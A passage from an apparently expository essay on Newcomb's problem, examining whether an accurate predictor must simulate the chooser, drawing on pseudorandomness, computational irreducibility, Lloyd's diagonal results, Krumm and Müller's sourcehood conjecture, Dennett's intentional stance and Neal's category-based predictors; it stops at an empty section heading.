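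Hiding a number doesn't necessarily hide a choice based on it either. Blum and Micali observe that the numbers in a sequence could be unpredictable even though each of their bits is easy to guess. Suppose a chooser picks a secret 300-digit prime and takes both boxes if it is odd. Nobody could guess the prime, but anyone could predict her choice, because every prime above 2 is odd.

### A predictor without the seed

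Suppose a chooser makes her choices using a good pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. The predictor knows the generator but not the seed. Its accuracy depends on how many of her choices it has seen and how long it can compute.

| What the predictor has besides the generator | Computing time | Accuracy for her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier choices | Unlimited | About 0.5 |
| Many earlier choices | Limited | About 0.5 |
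| 150 or more earlier choices | Enough to try every seed | Very close to 1 |
| The seed | Enough to run the generator | 1 |

Each choice rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 150 choices, the true seed is almost certainly the only one left, so a predictor with unlimited time could identify it and compute everything she does next. But there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> seeds, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

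Pseudorandomness therefore matters most when an agent chooses repeatedly, as in Leslie's story of twenty thousand choices. Neal assumes that nobody plays the usual version of Newcomb's problem more than once. A predictor that has seen no earlier choices and knows nothing about the seed can't beat chance, however fast its computer is, because about half the seeds lead to each choice. The chooser is protected because the predictor doesn't know her secret, as in Aaronson's story.

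The difficulty of the calculation can matter for a single choice if the predictor has information that determines the secret without revealing it. In the toy example, suppose the chooser announces the remainder 13, keeps the starting number 7 to herself, and takes both boxes because 7 is odd. Only one whole number from 0 to 32 has a cube that leaves 13 when divided by 33, so the predictor can find the 7, and therefore her choice, by trying all 33 numbers. If 33 were replaced by the product of two huge primes, the remainder would still determine her choice, but the predictor would have no known way to work it out in time unless it also knew the primes. Lagarias describes a proof that a method for guessing whether the starting number is odd, even if only slightly more accurate than chance, would let someone recover the whole number.

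A predictor that can't compute the bit may still know that the chooser will use one. Under Nozick's rule about random events, it might then leave the opaque box empty. Neal considers that rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever a participant reasons with logarithms. Someone who hashes a memory is only doing arithmetic, so the comparison applies to her almost literally.

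Without such a rule, a predictor that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5 for this chooser. Under EDT, one box is then worth $500,000 and both boxes are worth $501,000, so she should take both, as she should under CDT. By making herself unpredictable, she has removed her reason under EDT for taking one box.

### A predictor with the seed

Blum and Micali stress that the security of their generators depends on keeping the seed secret, not the program. A predictor can compute the chooser's choice exactly if it has the seed, knows which generator she will use and has time to run it. It doesn't need to know anything about her childhood or mood, as long as they don't affect whether she follows the result.

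This is a problem for the argument that prediction requires a copy of the agent. Running SHA-256 on "hello" may structurally simulate the calculation she does, but it doesn't simulate her. The calculation lacks nearly all the mental states that make up her mind, such as her feelings about camp counsellors, so functionalism gives no reason to think it has her experiences.

Requiring the predictor to be right about a huge range of choices doesn't help either. Goldreich describes *pseudorandom functions*, which use a short seed to assign a random-looking answer to every possible question. A chooser could decide by applying one to a description of her situation, such as the date, the weather and what she had for breakfast. With a 128-bit seed and descriptions of the same length, the function would cover 2<sup>128</sup> situations. Someone who had seen her choices in thousands of them couldn't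 efficiently predict the next. Someone with the seed could predict her choice in every situation, despite knowing only those 128 bits about her and the rule she follows.

Getting the seed may be harder than using it. If she settled on it years ago, a predictor that could read her memories might find it during the examination. But in Neal's version of the problem she deliberates after the examination, and she could wait until then to choose a memory to hash. The predictor would have to foresee which memory she will pick and how she will write it down. If it can do that only by following her thoughts, it may need to simulate much of her. That difficulty would come from how she arrives at the seed, so it would also arise if she were counting letters instead of hashing.

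She may also make mistakes. Computing SHA-256 by hand takes 64 rounds of arithmetic even for a short text, and one early slip will scramble the result. If she slips with probability *e*, and a slip changes the last bit half the time, a predictor that does the calculation correctly will be right with probability 1 − *e*/2. To reach Neal's figure of 0.9999, either she must slip at most once in 5,000 attempts or the predictor must foresee her slips. It must also foresee whether she will follow the result or change her mind when following it means leaving $1,000 behind. A chooser who used a computer and always followed its output would avoid both complications, and predicting her would require much less knowledge of her mind.

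In each of these examples, the generator is small and separable from the rest of the agent. But an agent's ordinary deliberation might be hard to predict because of how the whole process works, with memories and moods affecting one another throughout and no single calculation producing the final bit. The "seed" would then be a large part of the agent's internal state, and running the generator might amount to simulating the agent. Yao's theorem doesn't establish whether human deliberation is like this. It limits what efficient predictors can do without the seed, but it doesn't restrict how a predictor with the seed computes the choice.

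## The stronger claim that prediction must retrace the process

A predictor that knows everything relevant about a chooser, including her memories, mood and seed, still has to work out her choice from what it knows. Some writers think it can do this only by going through the same steps of deliberation that she will, from beginning to end. If they are right, a reliable output match requires a structural simulation.

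### Computational irreducibility

The idea comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, with a rule that computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, as there were for the chooser with three bits of memory.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours was 1. Starting from a single 1, the next four rows are 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001. You can find row 1,024 without computing the rows before it, because every row whose number is a power of two consists of a 1, a run of zeros and another 1. From the same start, the next three rows under rule 30 are 111, 11001 and 1101111. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) could see no reasonable way to write down a distant row of this pattern directly.

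Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to carry out all *n* steps. He conjectured that there is usually no shortcut. In 2002 he wrote that he "strongly" suspected the overall behaviour of our brains is an irreducible computation, and that this might explain why our wills appear to be free (quoted in Krumm and Müller 2023, *Free Agency and Determinism*).

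Zwirn and Delahaye found Wolfram's wording too strict. A program might compute a slightly altered version of every row and correct only the last one. It would never go through the automaton's own states, but it would hardly count as a shortcut. They therefore define irreducibility for any function *f* on the whole numbers, where *f*(*n*) could be, for example, the state of an agent's brain after *n* moments:

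1. An *enumerating program* computes *f*(*n*) by writing down *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order.
2. A program *approximates* an enumerating program if, on its way to *f*(*n*), it writes down data from which a fixed procedure can quickly recover *f*(1) to *f*(*n* − 1), in order. "Quickly" means in a vanishing fraction of the average time that the fastest enumerating program spends on each value. If that program needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for *n* values, it averages *n*<sup>2</sup> steps per value, so recovering a value in *n* steps would be quick enough.
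3. The function is irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* approximates an enumerating program.

They then prove that no program can compute an irreducible function substantially faster than the fastest enumerating program. Any program that computes the function becomes an enumerating program if it is made to pause and recover each value as soon as it has written the data for that value. The pauses add almost nothing to its running time. If the original program were much faster than every enumerating program, the modified one would be too, including itself, which is impossible.

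The theorem is less useful than it could be because no one knows of an irreducible function. Zwirn and Delahaye list some candidates, including rule 30, the factorials and the *n*th prime number, but they don't prove that any of them qualifies. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), proving that irreducible functions exist remains an open problem. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility also depends on how we represent the problem. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a gas, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law.

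Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility concerns general methods that work for every *n*, so a single choice can't be irreducible in their sense, even if human deliberation is. They note that the fastest program for any single result is one that prints it. A program that prints "one box" computes a one-boxer's choice without following her thoughts, though this doesn't help a predictor that doesn't yet know what to print.

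Irreducibility limits how far a predictor can reduce the number of steps, but a faster computer can forecast the outcome in time by carrying out the same steps sooner. So if Wolfram is right about people, Newcomb's predictor could exist, but it would have to simulate them.

### Lloyd's two results

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), relies on proved theorems from computer science. He treats an agent as a *decider*, a program that receives a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. He first shows that no program can correctly predict every decider's response to every problem.

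The proof uses a *diagonal argument*. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and put their answers in a table, which might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives no, no, yes. A decider that gave these answers would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2 and from decider 3 on problem 3.

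Suppose a program could forecast every entry in the full table, including the cases where a decider never answers. We could then use it to build a new decider. Given problem *k*, the new decider looks up the forecast for decider *k* on problem *k* and gives the opposite answer, or says yes if the forecast is that decider *k* will never answer. The new decider is also a program, so it has a number. On the problem with that number, its answer contradicts the forecast, so no such forecasting program can exist. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the same argument to an agent who falsifies any forecast about herself, though Newcomb's chooser never learns the forecast.

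This proof lets deciders think forever, which people choosing between boxes can't do. Lloyd's second result therefore gives every decider a limit of *T* steps, which depends on the lengths of its program and of the problem, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. A program can now forecast every decider correctly by running it until it answers or reaches its limit. But if a forecasting program always finished within the limit itself, a decider that reversed its forecasts could do so too, apart from minor overheads. That decider would have its own row in the table, and the forecast for it would again be wrong. So any general forecasting method must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

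Lloyd takes this argument from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who used it in 1965 to study how much computers can do in a given time. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, a computer has *f*(*n*) steps for a problem of length *n*, where *f*(*n*) is greater than *n*. Multiplying the number of steps by any factor that grows faster than log *n* lets it solve some problems that no program could solve within *f*(*n*) steps. For example, some problems take more than about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps but can be solved in about *n*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n*.

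Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can make a universal machine, one that can run any program, faster by more than a factor of about log<sup>2</sup> *n*. If someone could, every program run on it would speed up, including programs for problems that, according to the theorem, can't be solved that quickly. So no shortcut works for every program.

### A predictor with more computing power

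Aaronson notes in his 2013 essay that a system one observer can't predict may be perfectly predictable to another. Lloyd's theorem is consistent with this, because it shows that a forecasting program can't always keep within the deciders' own time limit but doesn't rule out that a predictor with somewhat more computing power could forecast all of them.

The extra power required is modest. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a universal machine can simulate other machines with only a logarithmic slowdown. If a chooser deliberates for a million steps, the slowdown is a factor of about 20 (the base-2 logarithm of a million), ignoring constant factors. A machine about 20 times faster than her could therefore keep up, and a still faster one could finish before she did. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates your brain faster than real time and presents you with your decision before you reach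 it.

Lloyd also overstates his theorem when he says that anyone predicting our decisions must "on average" do at least as much computing as we do. The theorem shows that a method covering every decider must *sometimes* take longer than the decider does. It doesn't establish an average or show that any particular person is one of the hard cases. Lloyd's own lunches in Santa Fe are a good counterexample. He used to study the menu at Josie's for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice, and his wife knew all along that he would.

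The first result doesn't rule out high accuracy either. Lloyd reports that a forecasting algorithm that is allowed to make mistakes must fail some of the time, but better algorithms can fail less and less often. Newcomb's predictor could be accurate with probability 0.9999 without contradicting that result.

Neither theorem covers how a successful predictor reaches its answer. A method that takes longer than the chooser might still use completely different steps from hers. Showing that prediction requires structural simulation would take a theorem about those steps.

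### John the cook

Krumm and Müller try to formulate such a theorem. They describe a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts and chooses among them according to his mood. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and other mornings he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho.

Suppose physics is deterministic and a computer can calculate what will happen. One evening a machine scans John's apartment and everything in it, including John's brain and body, and begins to simulate it all. The experimenters lock the computer and the scan in a safe, so nothing that happens afterwards can affect the result. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John the forecast right away. Otherwise they can invite him to the laboratory later and open the safe in front of him.

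The computer in the safe simulated John's morning from the state of his apartment the night before and correctly predicted that he would make an omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that whether this means his thoughts that morning made no difference depends on how the computer got its answer. If it could find the answer by completely unrelated means, John may be right to worry. But if it had to represent his memory of his wife and his feelings about her, those thoughts were indispensable, and the computer merely contained another instance of them.

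Whether prediction must retrace the process doesn't depend on how long the computation takes, so Krumm and Müller set aside the time limits that matter to Wolfram and Lloyd. They say that a process has *computational sourcehood* if attempts to reproduce its outputs can typically succeed only through an almost exact step-by-step simulation that contains everything functionally relevant about it, however long this takes. Speed matters in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has to finish before it fills the box, but a slow simulation of the chooser would contain as much of her as a fast one.

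### The conjecture about universal machines

Krumm and Müller state their claim in terms of Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. John is a machine *T*, and his apartment and brain on the previous evening are its input *x*. The computer in the safe is a universal machine *U*, which can take a description *p*<sub>*T*</sub> of any machine and reproduce its output:

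*U*(*p*<sub>*T*</sub>, *x*) = *T*(*x*)

The equation requires only that the outputs match. The conjecture is that, for a large class of machines *T* and for most inputs, every universal machine's computation must also contain exact copies of the successive states of *T*, in some suitable form and at suitable times.

They show that a standard universal machine from a 1977 textbook by Frederick Hennie works this way. Its tape holds a list of *T*'s rules, a copy of *T*'s tape and a buffer. In each cycle, the machine copies *T*'s current internal state and the symbol that *T* is reading into the buffer. It then searches the list for the rule that applies, writes the new symbol on the copy of *T*'s tape and moves a marker to show where *T* will read next. Anyone who looked at the tape at the start of each cycle could work out *T*'s *configuration* (its complete state) by finding the markers and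 counting symbols.

But the textbook machine retraces *T* because Hennie designed it to. The conjecture is about all universal machines, including designs nobody has thought of.

### Why the definitions fail

The conjecture can't cover every machine *T*. Suppose *T* computes an enormous prime number, ignores it and halts without writing any output. A universal machine could recognize the description of *T* and halt immediately. Adding idle internal states to *T* produces infinitely many such exceptions. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class that excludes trivial or extremely inefficient machines, but they haven't defined this class precisely.

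It is harder to say when one machine contains copies of another machine's states. The copies will be encoded, so the definition needs a *read-out function*, which translates configurations of *U* into configurations of *T*. If the read-out function must leave every configuration unchanged, a machine can simulate only machines that behave exactly as it does, and even Hennie's machine would fail the definition.

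Suppose instead that any computable read-out is allowed. Krumm and Müller describe a *clock machine*, which ignores its input and writes another 1 on its tape at every step. To produce John's 500th state, the read-out counts 500 ones and then runs John's program for 500 steps. By this definition the clock simulates John and every other machine, even though the read-out computes all of John's states. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the same problem for cellular automata. Without a limit on the decoder's complexity, even a trivial automaton counts as simulating a universal machine, so the paper requires the translation to be computationally reasonable.

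Krumm and Müller show that a strict time limit on the read-out isn't enough to exclude the clock. Any limit must allow the read-out to read the tape, which takes time at least proportional to the tape's length. After 500 steps, the clock's tape has 500 ones, so even the strictest limit allows the read-out about 500 steps, which is enough to run John's program itself.

A restriction to simple read-outs can also exclude genuine simulations. Suppose a universal machine retraces *T* step by step but keeps nearly all of *T*'s working memory encrypted. It decrypts each cell only when needed, then encrypts it again and erases the intermediate calculations. The key is a series of bits that take an extremely long time to compute. This machine goes through all of *T*'s states, but no simple function can read them off. Krumm and Müller present this as an informal argument that depends on three assumptions.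 If it is right, a definition based on simplicity can include the clock and exclude a machine that retraces *T*.

Their final proposal is that the read-out, simple or not, should preserve structure. If two configurations of *T* are close together, the configurations of *U* that represent them should be close together too. In Hennie's machine, changing one bit of *T*'s memory changes only a few bits of *U*'s. The clock fails this test, at least if we measure closeness by counting differences in the inputs and in the number of steps, because two configurations of *T* that differ by a single bit may require very different inputs or numbers of ticks to represent them. The encrypted machine looks more promising, since changing one bit of *T*'s working memory changes only one encrypted bit.

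Krumm and Müller doubt that counting differences is the best measure of closeness and suggest that a satisfactory definition may need more advanced mathematics. They have not yet fully stated the conjecture or proved it.

The conjecture is also hard to apply to a particular person. Suppose *T* is a machine that divides numbers by 7 using long division. We could build a universal machine that, when given *T*'s description, multiplies by one-seventh instead, to as many decimal places as it needs, but simulates every other machine in the usual way. It would still be universal, but it would never hold the remainders that *T* writes down. So *T* can't belong to a class of machines that every universal machine must retrace, even though long division is neither trivial nor very inefficient.

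The same construction would exclude John if there were any other way to compute his breakfasts. Putting him in the class therefore assumes that no other way exists, which is what the conjecture was supposed to help establish. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), an earlier version of Krumm and Müller's paper, more cautiously suggests that many universal machines, but perhaps not all, might have to retrace John step by step. That would be a weaker basis for concluding that Newcomb's predictor must contain a copy of the chooser, because the predictor might be one of the exceptions.

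### Forecasting new knowledge

Chiara Marletto, a physicist who works on constructor theory, gives a different reason why prediction might require simulation. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* replaces the money with puppies and the chooser with an automaton that wants as many puppies as possible. The predictor puts one puppy in each box if it forecasts that the automaton will open both, and three in A and one in B if it forecasts that the automaton will open only A. The predictor knows the automaton's initial state and the deterministic laws that govern it, and forecasts the choice by running a simulation.

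Marletto then replaces the automaton with a person who has free will, which she understands as the capacity to create knowledge to make a choice. She argues that a perfect predictor is still possible, even though nobody can know a new idea before someone has created it. The predictor can create the relevant knowledge by simulating the person, and on her view this is the only way to do it. The simulation is then as creative as the person. Nobody can predict the simulation's choice, but once the simulation has made it, the predictor knows what the person will do.

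She contrasts this with an automaton that bases its choice on the outcome of a quantum measurement. The laws of quantum mechanics rule out a perfect forecast of that choice, even with a simulation. But the difficulty of forecasting new knowledge disappears once the knowledge exists somewhere.

This last point suggests an objection to her argument. Even if somebody has to create the knowledge before the predictor can use it, that somebody need not be a simulation of the chooser. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus without simulating each other. A predictor might likewise arrive at the chooser's idea by its own reasoning and see which boxes the idea would lead the chooser to take. It would still need to know that the chooser would have that idea, but this might require much less than repeating all the thoughts that led to it.

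Most people who face Newcomb's boxes may not create any relevant knowledge. The main arguments for taking one box and for taking both have been in print since 1969. Someone who works out one of them for herself may find it new, but the predictor can already know it. Marletto's argument is more persuasive for a chooser who has an idea that nobody has had before.

### Retracing and free agency

In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) discusses several of these arguments and distinguishes them from his own account of free agency. He accepts that irreducibility can explain why the future behaviour of a deterministic process may not be knowable much before the process produces it. He also notes that Lloyd uses his results to explain the *impression* of free will.

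Clech mainly disagrees with Krumm and Müller about what would follow if simulation were unavoidable. They would regard John as the source of his breakfast choice because nobody could reproduce it without representing his thoughts. Clech says this isn't enough if some complete earlier mechanism had already fixed the choice. He requires that earlier causes leave more than one course of action open, and that the act itself first settle which one the agent takes. He treats the amount of computation a forecast needs as a separate question.

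In a preprint dated 23 September 2026, Clech argues from axioms. He derives that P does not equal NP, but only with further assumptions about how predictors could operate and how completed acts could be verified. He says he hasn't proved that human decision-making satisfies these assumptions. He also doesn't try to show that a predictor must retrace the chooser's deliberation. He objects that even if it must, John might not be the source of his choice of breakfast.

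## The view that outward regularities are enough

Lloyd's wife knew what he would order at Josie's because she had seen him order before and knew what he liked. She didn't need to scan his brain. People often predict each other this way, and many of their predictions are very good. Anyone who thinks Newcomb's predictor must simulate the chooser has to explain why it couldn't work in the same way.

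### Forecasting from beliefs and aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you could predict an alarm clock's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you ignore the materials, assume that the clock works as its maker intended, and predict that it will ring at the time you set. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict a person in this way, you:

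1. assume that she is rational;
2. work out what she ought to believe, given what she has had the chance to learn;
3. work out what she ought to want, starting with basics such as food and comfort and adding whatever she says she wants;
4. predict that she will do what best serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

None of these steps requires looking inside her head.

Dennett imagines a forecasting contest between an ordinary Earthling and a Martian physicist who can track every particle. They watch a woman answer her telephone. The caller tells her that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation, which includes the car braking at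 an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The Martian can't understand how the Earthling knew that the man who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

The Earthling's forecast succeeds partly because it leaves out so much detail. It would still be right if the man took another road or bought a different wine. Dennett similarly notes that a stockbroker could place the same order for 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements on the telephone. Newcomb's predictor also has to predict only whether the chooser takes one box or both, not which hand she uses or what she mutters while deciding.

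The intentional stance is much worse at predicting details. Dennett concedes that it can't predict a trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, though it may give good reason to think that the trader won't buy utilities today. In chess, it usually narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit.

Chess is an awkward comparison for using this method on Newcomb's problem. The chooser has only two options, and there is a well-known argument for each. Assuming she is rational doesn't settle which she will choose, so the predictor also needs to know which argument she finds convincing. It may be able to learn this from what she has said or written.

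Dennett separates two claims that bear on whether success from the intentional stance shows that a predictor has captured something of the agent's inner workings. The first, which he considers "confirmed beyond skepticism", is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but treats it as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be false. If the outward pattern can exist without a matching inner one, a predictor that follows the outward pattern can be reliable without being a structural simulation.

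### Simple patterns and their errors

A predictor that ignores most of what happens inside an agent will make some mistakes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains why it may still be a good predictor. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white stripes with a few stray dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

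Suppose that Jones and Brown bet on the colour of each successive dot. Jones bets on the stripes and allows for a certain number of errors. Brown has also found some order in the stray dots, so he is wrong less often, but he has to do much more work for each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because his simpler method lets him place more bets.

Predicting from outward regularities can take far less work than tracing the underlying mechanism. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton made of a two-dimensional grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the physical stance would mean updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could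 look for its best move instead. That prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine. Similarly, predicting that a person will duck when you throw a brick at him takes far less work than tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

Coarse forecasts like these may take very little work even if the underlying process is computationally irreducible.

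Someone looking for White's best move has to think about chess, and a defender of the simulation argument might call this a rough simulation of the player. Neal's predictor doesn't simulate the agent even in this rough sense.

### Sorting people into categories

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, records how often people in each category take one box, and usually predicts the more common choice. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These characteristics needn't cause anyone's choice. Height probably has little effect on how people think about the boxes, but it is related to sex, which might be related to their choices.

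The predictor can't just forecast the more common choice for everyone, because Neal's version of the problem requires it to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first saw no puzzle in a predictor that was right 90 per cent of the time. He thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could forecast this for everybody. He later realized he was mistaken about how people would choose. Even if he had been right, the predictor would have been wrong about every one-boxer.

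To equalize the accuracies, the predictor randomizes some of its forecasts. For each category *i*, let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be its share of the population, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> the proportion of its members who take one box, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability that the predictor forecasts one box for a member. Writing Σ for a sum over all the categories, the accuracies are:

- for one-boxers: *R*<sub>1</sub> = (Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) ÷ (Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)
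- for two-boxers: *R*<sub>2</sub> = (Σ (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) ÷ (Σ (1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The predictor knows the shares and proportions, so it looks for values of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that make *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> equal.

In one of Neal's examples, category 1 contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members take one box. Category 2 contains the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members take one box. Among 1,000 people, this gives:

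| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Category 2 (200 people) | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

If the predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone in category 1 and one box for everyone in category 2, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (an accuracy of 0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894).

If the predictor instead forecasts one box for a random 13.9 per cent of the people in category 1, it correctly predicts five or six more one-boxers on average, but gets about 105 two-boxers wrong whom it would otherwise have got right. Its accuracy becomes 0.770 for each group, the highest figure these categories allow for both at once.

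Randomizing lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 0.87 to 0.77, which is below the 0.85 that someone would get by predicting two boxes for all 1,000 people. But an outside observer can now expect the same accuracy whichever choice a person makes, and 0.77 is still far above the 0.5005 needed for EDT and CDT to conflict.

This predictor treats everyone in a category alike, whatever they are thinking. It needs only a way to tell the two categories apart and a few percentages. It is hard to see how the percentages could simulate anybody.

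### Collecting the data

The predictor must find out how often people in each category take one box. Neal thinks it can't just ask them, because people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Instead, it has to convince a sample of people that they are facing a real predictor with an accuracy of, say, 0.7, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants. It then watches what they choose and works out whether its categories would allow that accuracy. If they wouldn't, it tries again with new people and a lower figure. Once the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve, it can start making real predictions.

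Neal admits that this search could fail. People who believe the predictor is 70 per cent accurate might be predictable only 65 per cent of the time, people who believe it is 65 per cent accurate only 60 per cent of the time, and so on down to chance. He thinks this is unlikely, because he sees little reason why people would become less predictable when they think the predictor is less accurate. He doesn't expect anyone to carry out the scheme, for practical, ethical and financial reasons, but it requires only existing technology.

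More detailed categories would help, but just twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million combinations, and estimating the choices in each by counting would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model that considers the characteristics only in pairs would need just 231 numbers. The model would probably be wrong in places, so Neal suggests using it only to sort people into bands by their estimated chance of taking one box, such as under 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. The predictor would then use a new sample to count how often people in each band actually take one box, and these counts would be sound even if the model was poor.

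### What the chooser may know

Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers isn't enough for a proper Newcomb problem. Neal also requires that nothing the chooser knows should change how accurate she expects the prediction to be, given her choice. If *B* stands for everything she knows that might be relevant, the condition is:

Pr(correct | she takes one box and *B*) = Pr(correct | she takes both and *B*) = *R*

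*B* might include the fact that she lives in Paris, has a headache or hated her decision theory course.

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal quotes, shows how the condition can fail. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra predicts contestants' choices and is right 99 per cent of the time. A single working parent takes one box and wins $1 million. The next contestant is a philosophy student, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and wins $1,000.

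Neal points out that the student in this story, which seems to make fun of two-boxers, could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. She knows that Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student, and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. If she took one box, Cassandra would almost certainly be wrong, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't apply to her. Under EDT, too, she should take both boxes, since taking one would no longer be evidence that the million was there.

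The same thing can happen in the two-category example. A chooser who knows that she is in category 1, and knows how the predictor treats that category, should put the probability of the million being there at 0.139 whatever she does. She should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.139 if she takes one box and 0.861 if she takes both. An outside observer who doesn't know her category can still correctly put that probability at 0.770 in either case.

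The predictor could keep the chooser's figure at 0.770 by using categories that people can't identify for themselves, such as ones based on brain volume or gene variants. The condition can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea how its members choose. In Neal's examples with an accuracy of 0.7, a chooser in this position should expect exactly 0.7 if the two categories are the same size. If one category contains 80 per cent of people, she should expect about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller one. The predictor's record mostly reflects the larger group, so it is weaker evidence about a member of the smaller one.

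Private knowledge can have a similar effect. Neal considers a chooser with a characteristic that only a fifth of people share and the predictor doesn't know about. In one of his calculations, she should expect the predictor's accuracy to be 0.56, compared with about 0.73 for someone without the characteristic. EDT still recommends taking one box at that accuracy.

The predictor can make it harder for a chooser to think of herself as an exception by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that what seems unusual about her is common in her category. Neal doesn't claim this would always work. The student on the game show might be a former military intelligence officer who has never heard what other philosophy students think of the problem. She would no longer know what was in the box, but she might doubt that Cassandra's success with typical philosophy students was much evidence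 of how well Cassandra could predict her.

A chooser's confidence in a category predictor may depend on her not knowing exactly how it works. If a predictor accurately simulated her thoughts, she could know its method in full and still expect it to be right, as long as she didn't see the forecast.

### A database and a gene

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, psychologists who ran an experiment on Newcomb's problem, also describe a predictor that relies on outward evidence. In a passage that Neal quotes, they suggest that the predictor might just be an excellent judge of character, and that it could do remarkably well with a database of facts such as people's gender, background and appearance. They think that you should take both boxes if the predictor works this way.

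The philosopher John Pollock proposes that the predictor knows about a property strongly correlated with people's choices, perhaps a gene or an early childhood experience. In his story, as Neal reports it, a genetic test can reveal whether you have the "one box" or the "two box" variant, and therefore whether the million is there. Pollock thinks you should take both boxes whatever the result. He concludes that you should also take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 to be tested.

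The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this conclusion. Your choice is a sign of which variant you have only before the test, because afterwards you already know. An act could therefore be rational after the test without being rational before it. Neal sides with Pollock, because he finds it irrational to pay for information when you will take both boxes whatever you learn.

The gene story also makes the predictor's accuracy hard to explain. Pollock first supposes that the gene affects only the inclinations of people who haven't fully solved the problem. Those who have solved it, in his view, take both boxes. If the two variants are equally common, half of these people leave with $1,001,000 and half with $1,000, an average of $501,000. But then the predictor is right about only half of them, since a gene that influences only first inclinations can't be used to predict people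 who reason their way past them. Neal objects that these people aren't facing a Newcomb problem.

To predict careful reasoners, a predictor must use some property that is related to the conclusions they reach. Pollock suggests that if such a property exists, their choices might not really be voluntary. Neal replies that their choices would then be equally involuntary even if no predictor used the property.

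Neal prefers the story of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, reading and diet, and may also differ in their first inclinations about the boxes, in the examples of deliberation they know, and in how carefully they think. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has the churches' membership lists, the library's borrowing records or everybody's bowling scores. If good bowlers tend to take one box, the predictor doesn't need to know why.

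Predicting a careful decision may not require following the person's reasoning, because people who deliberate for a long time may still make the same decision as others with a similar background.

### Choices that turn on a passing thought

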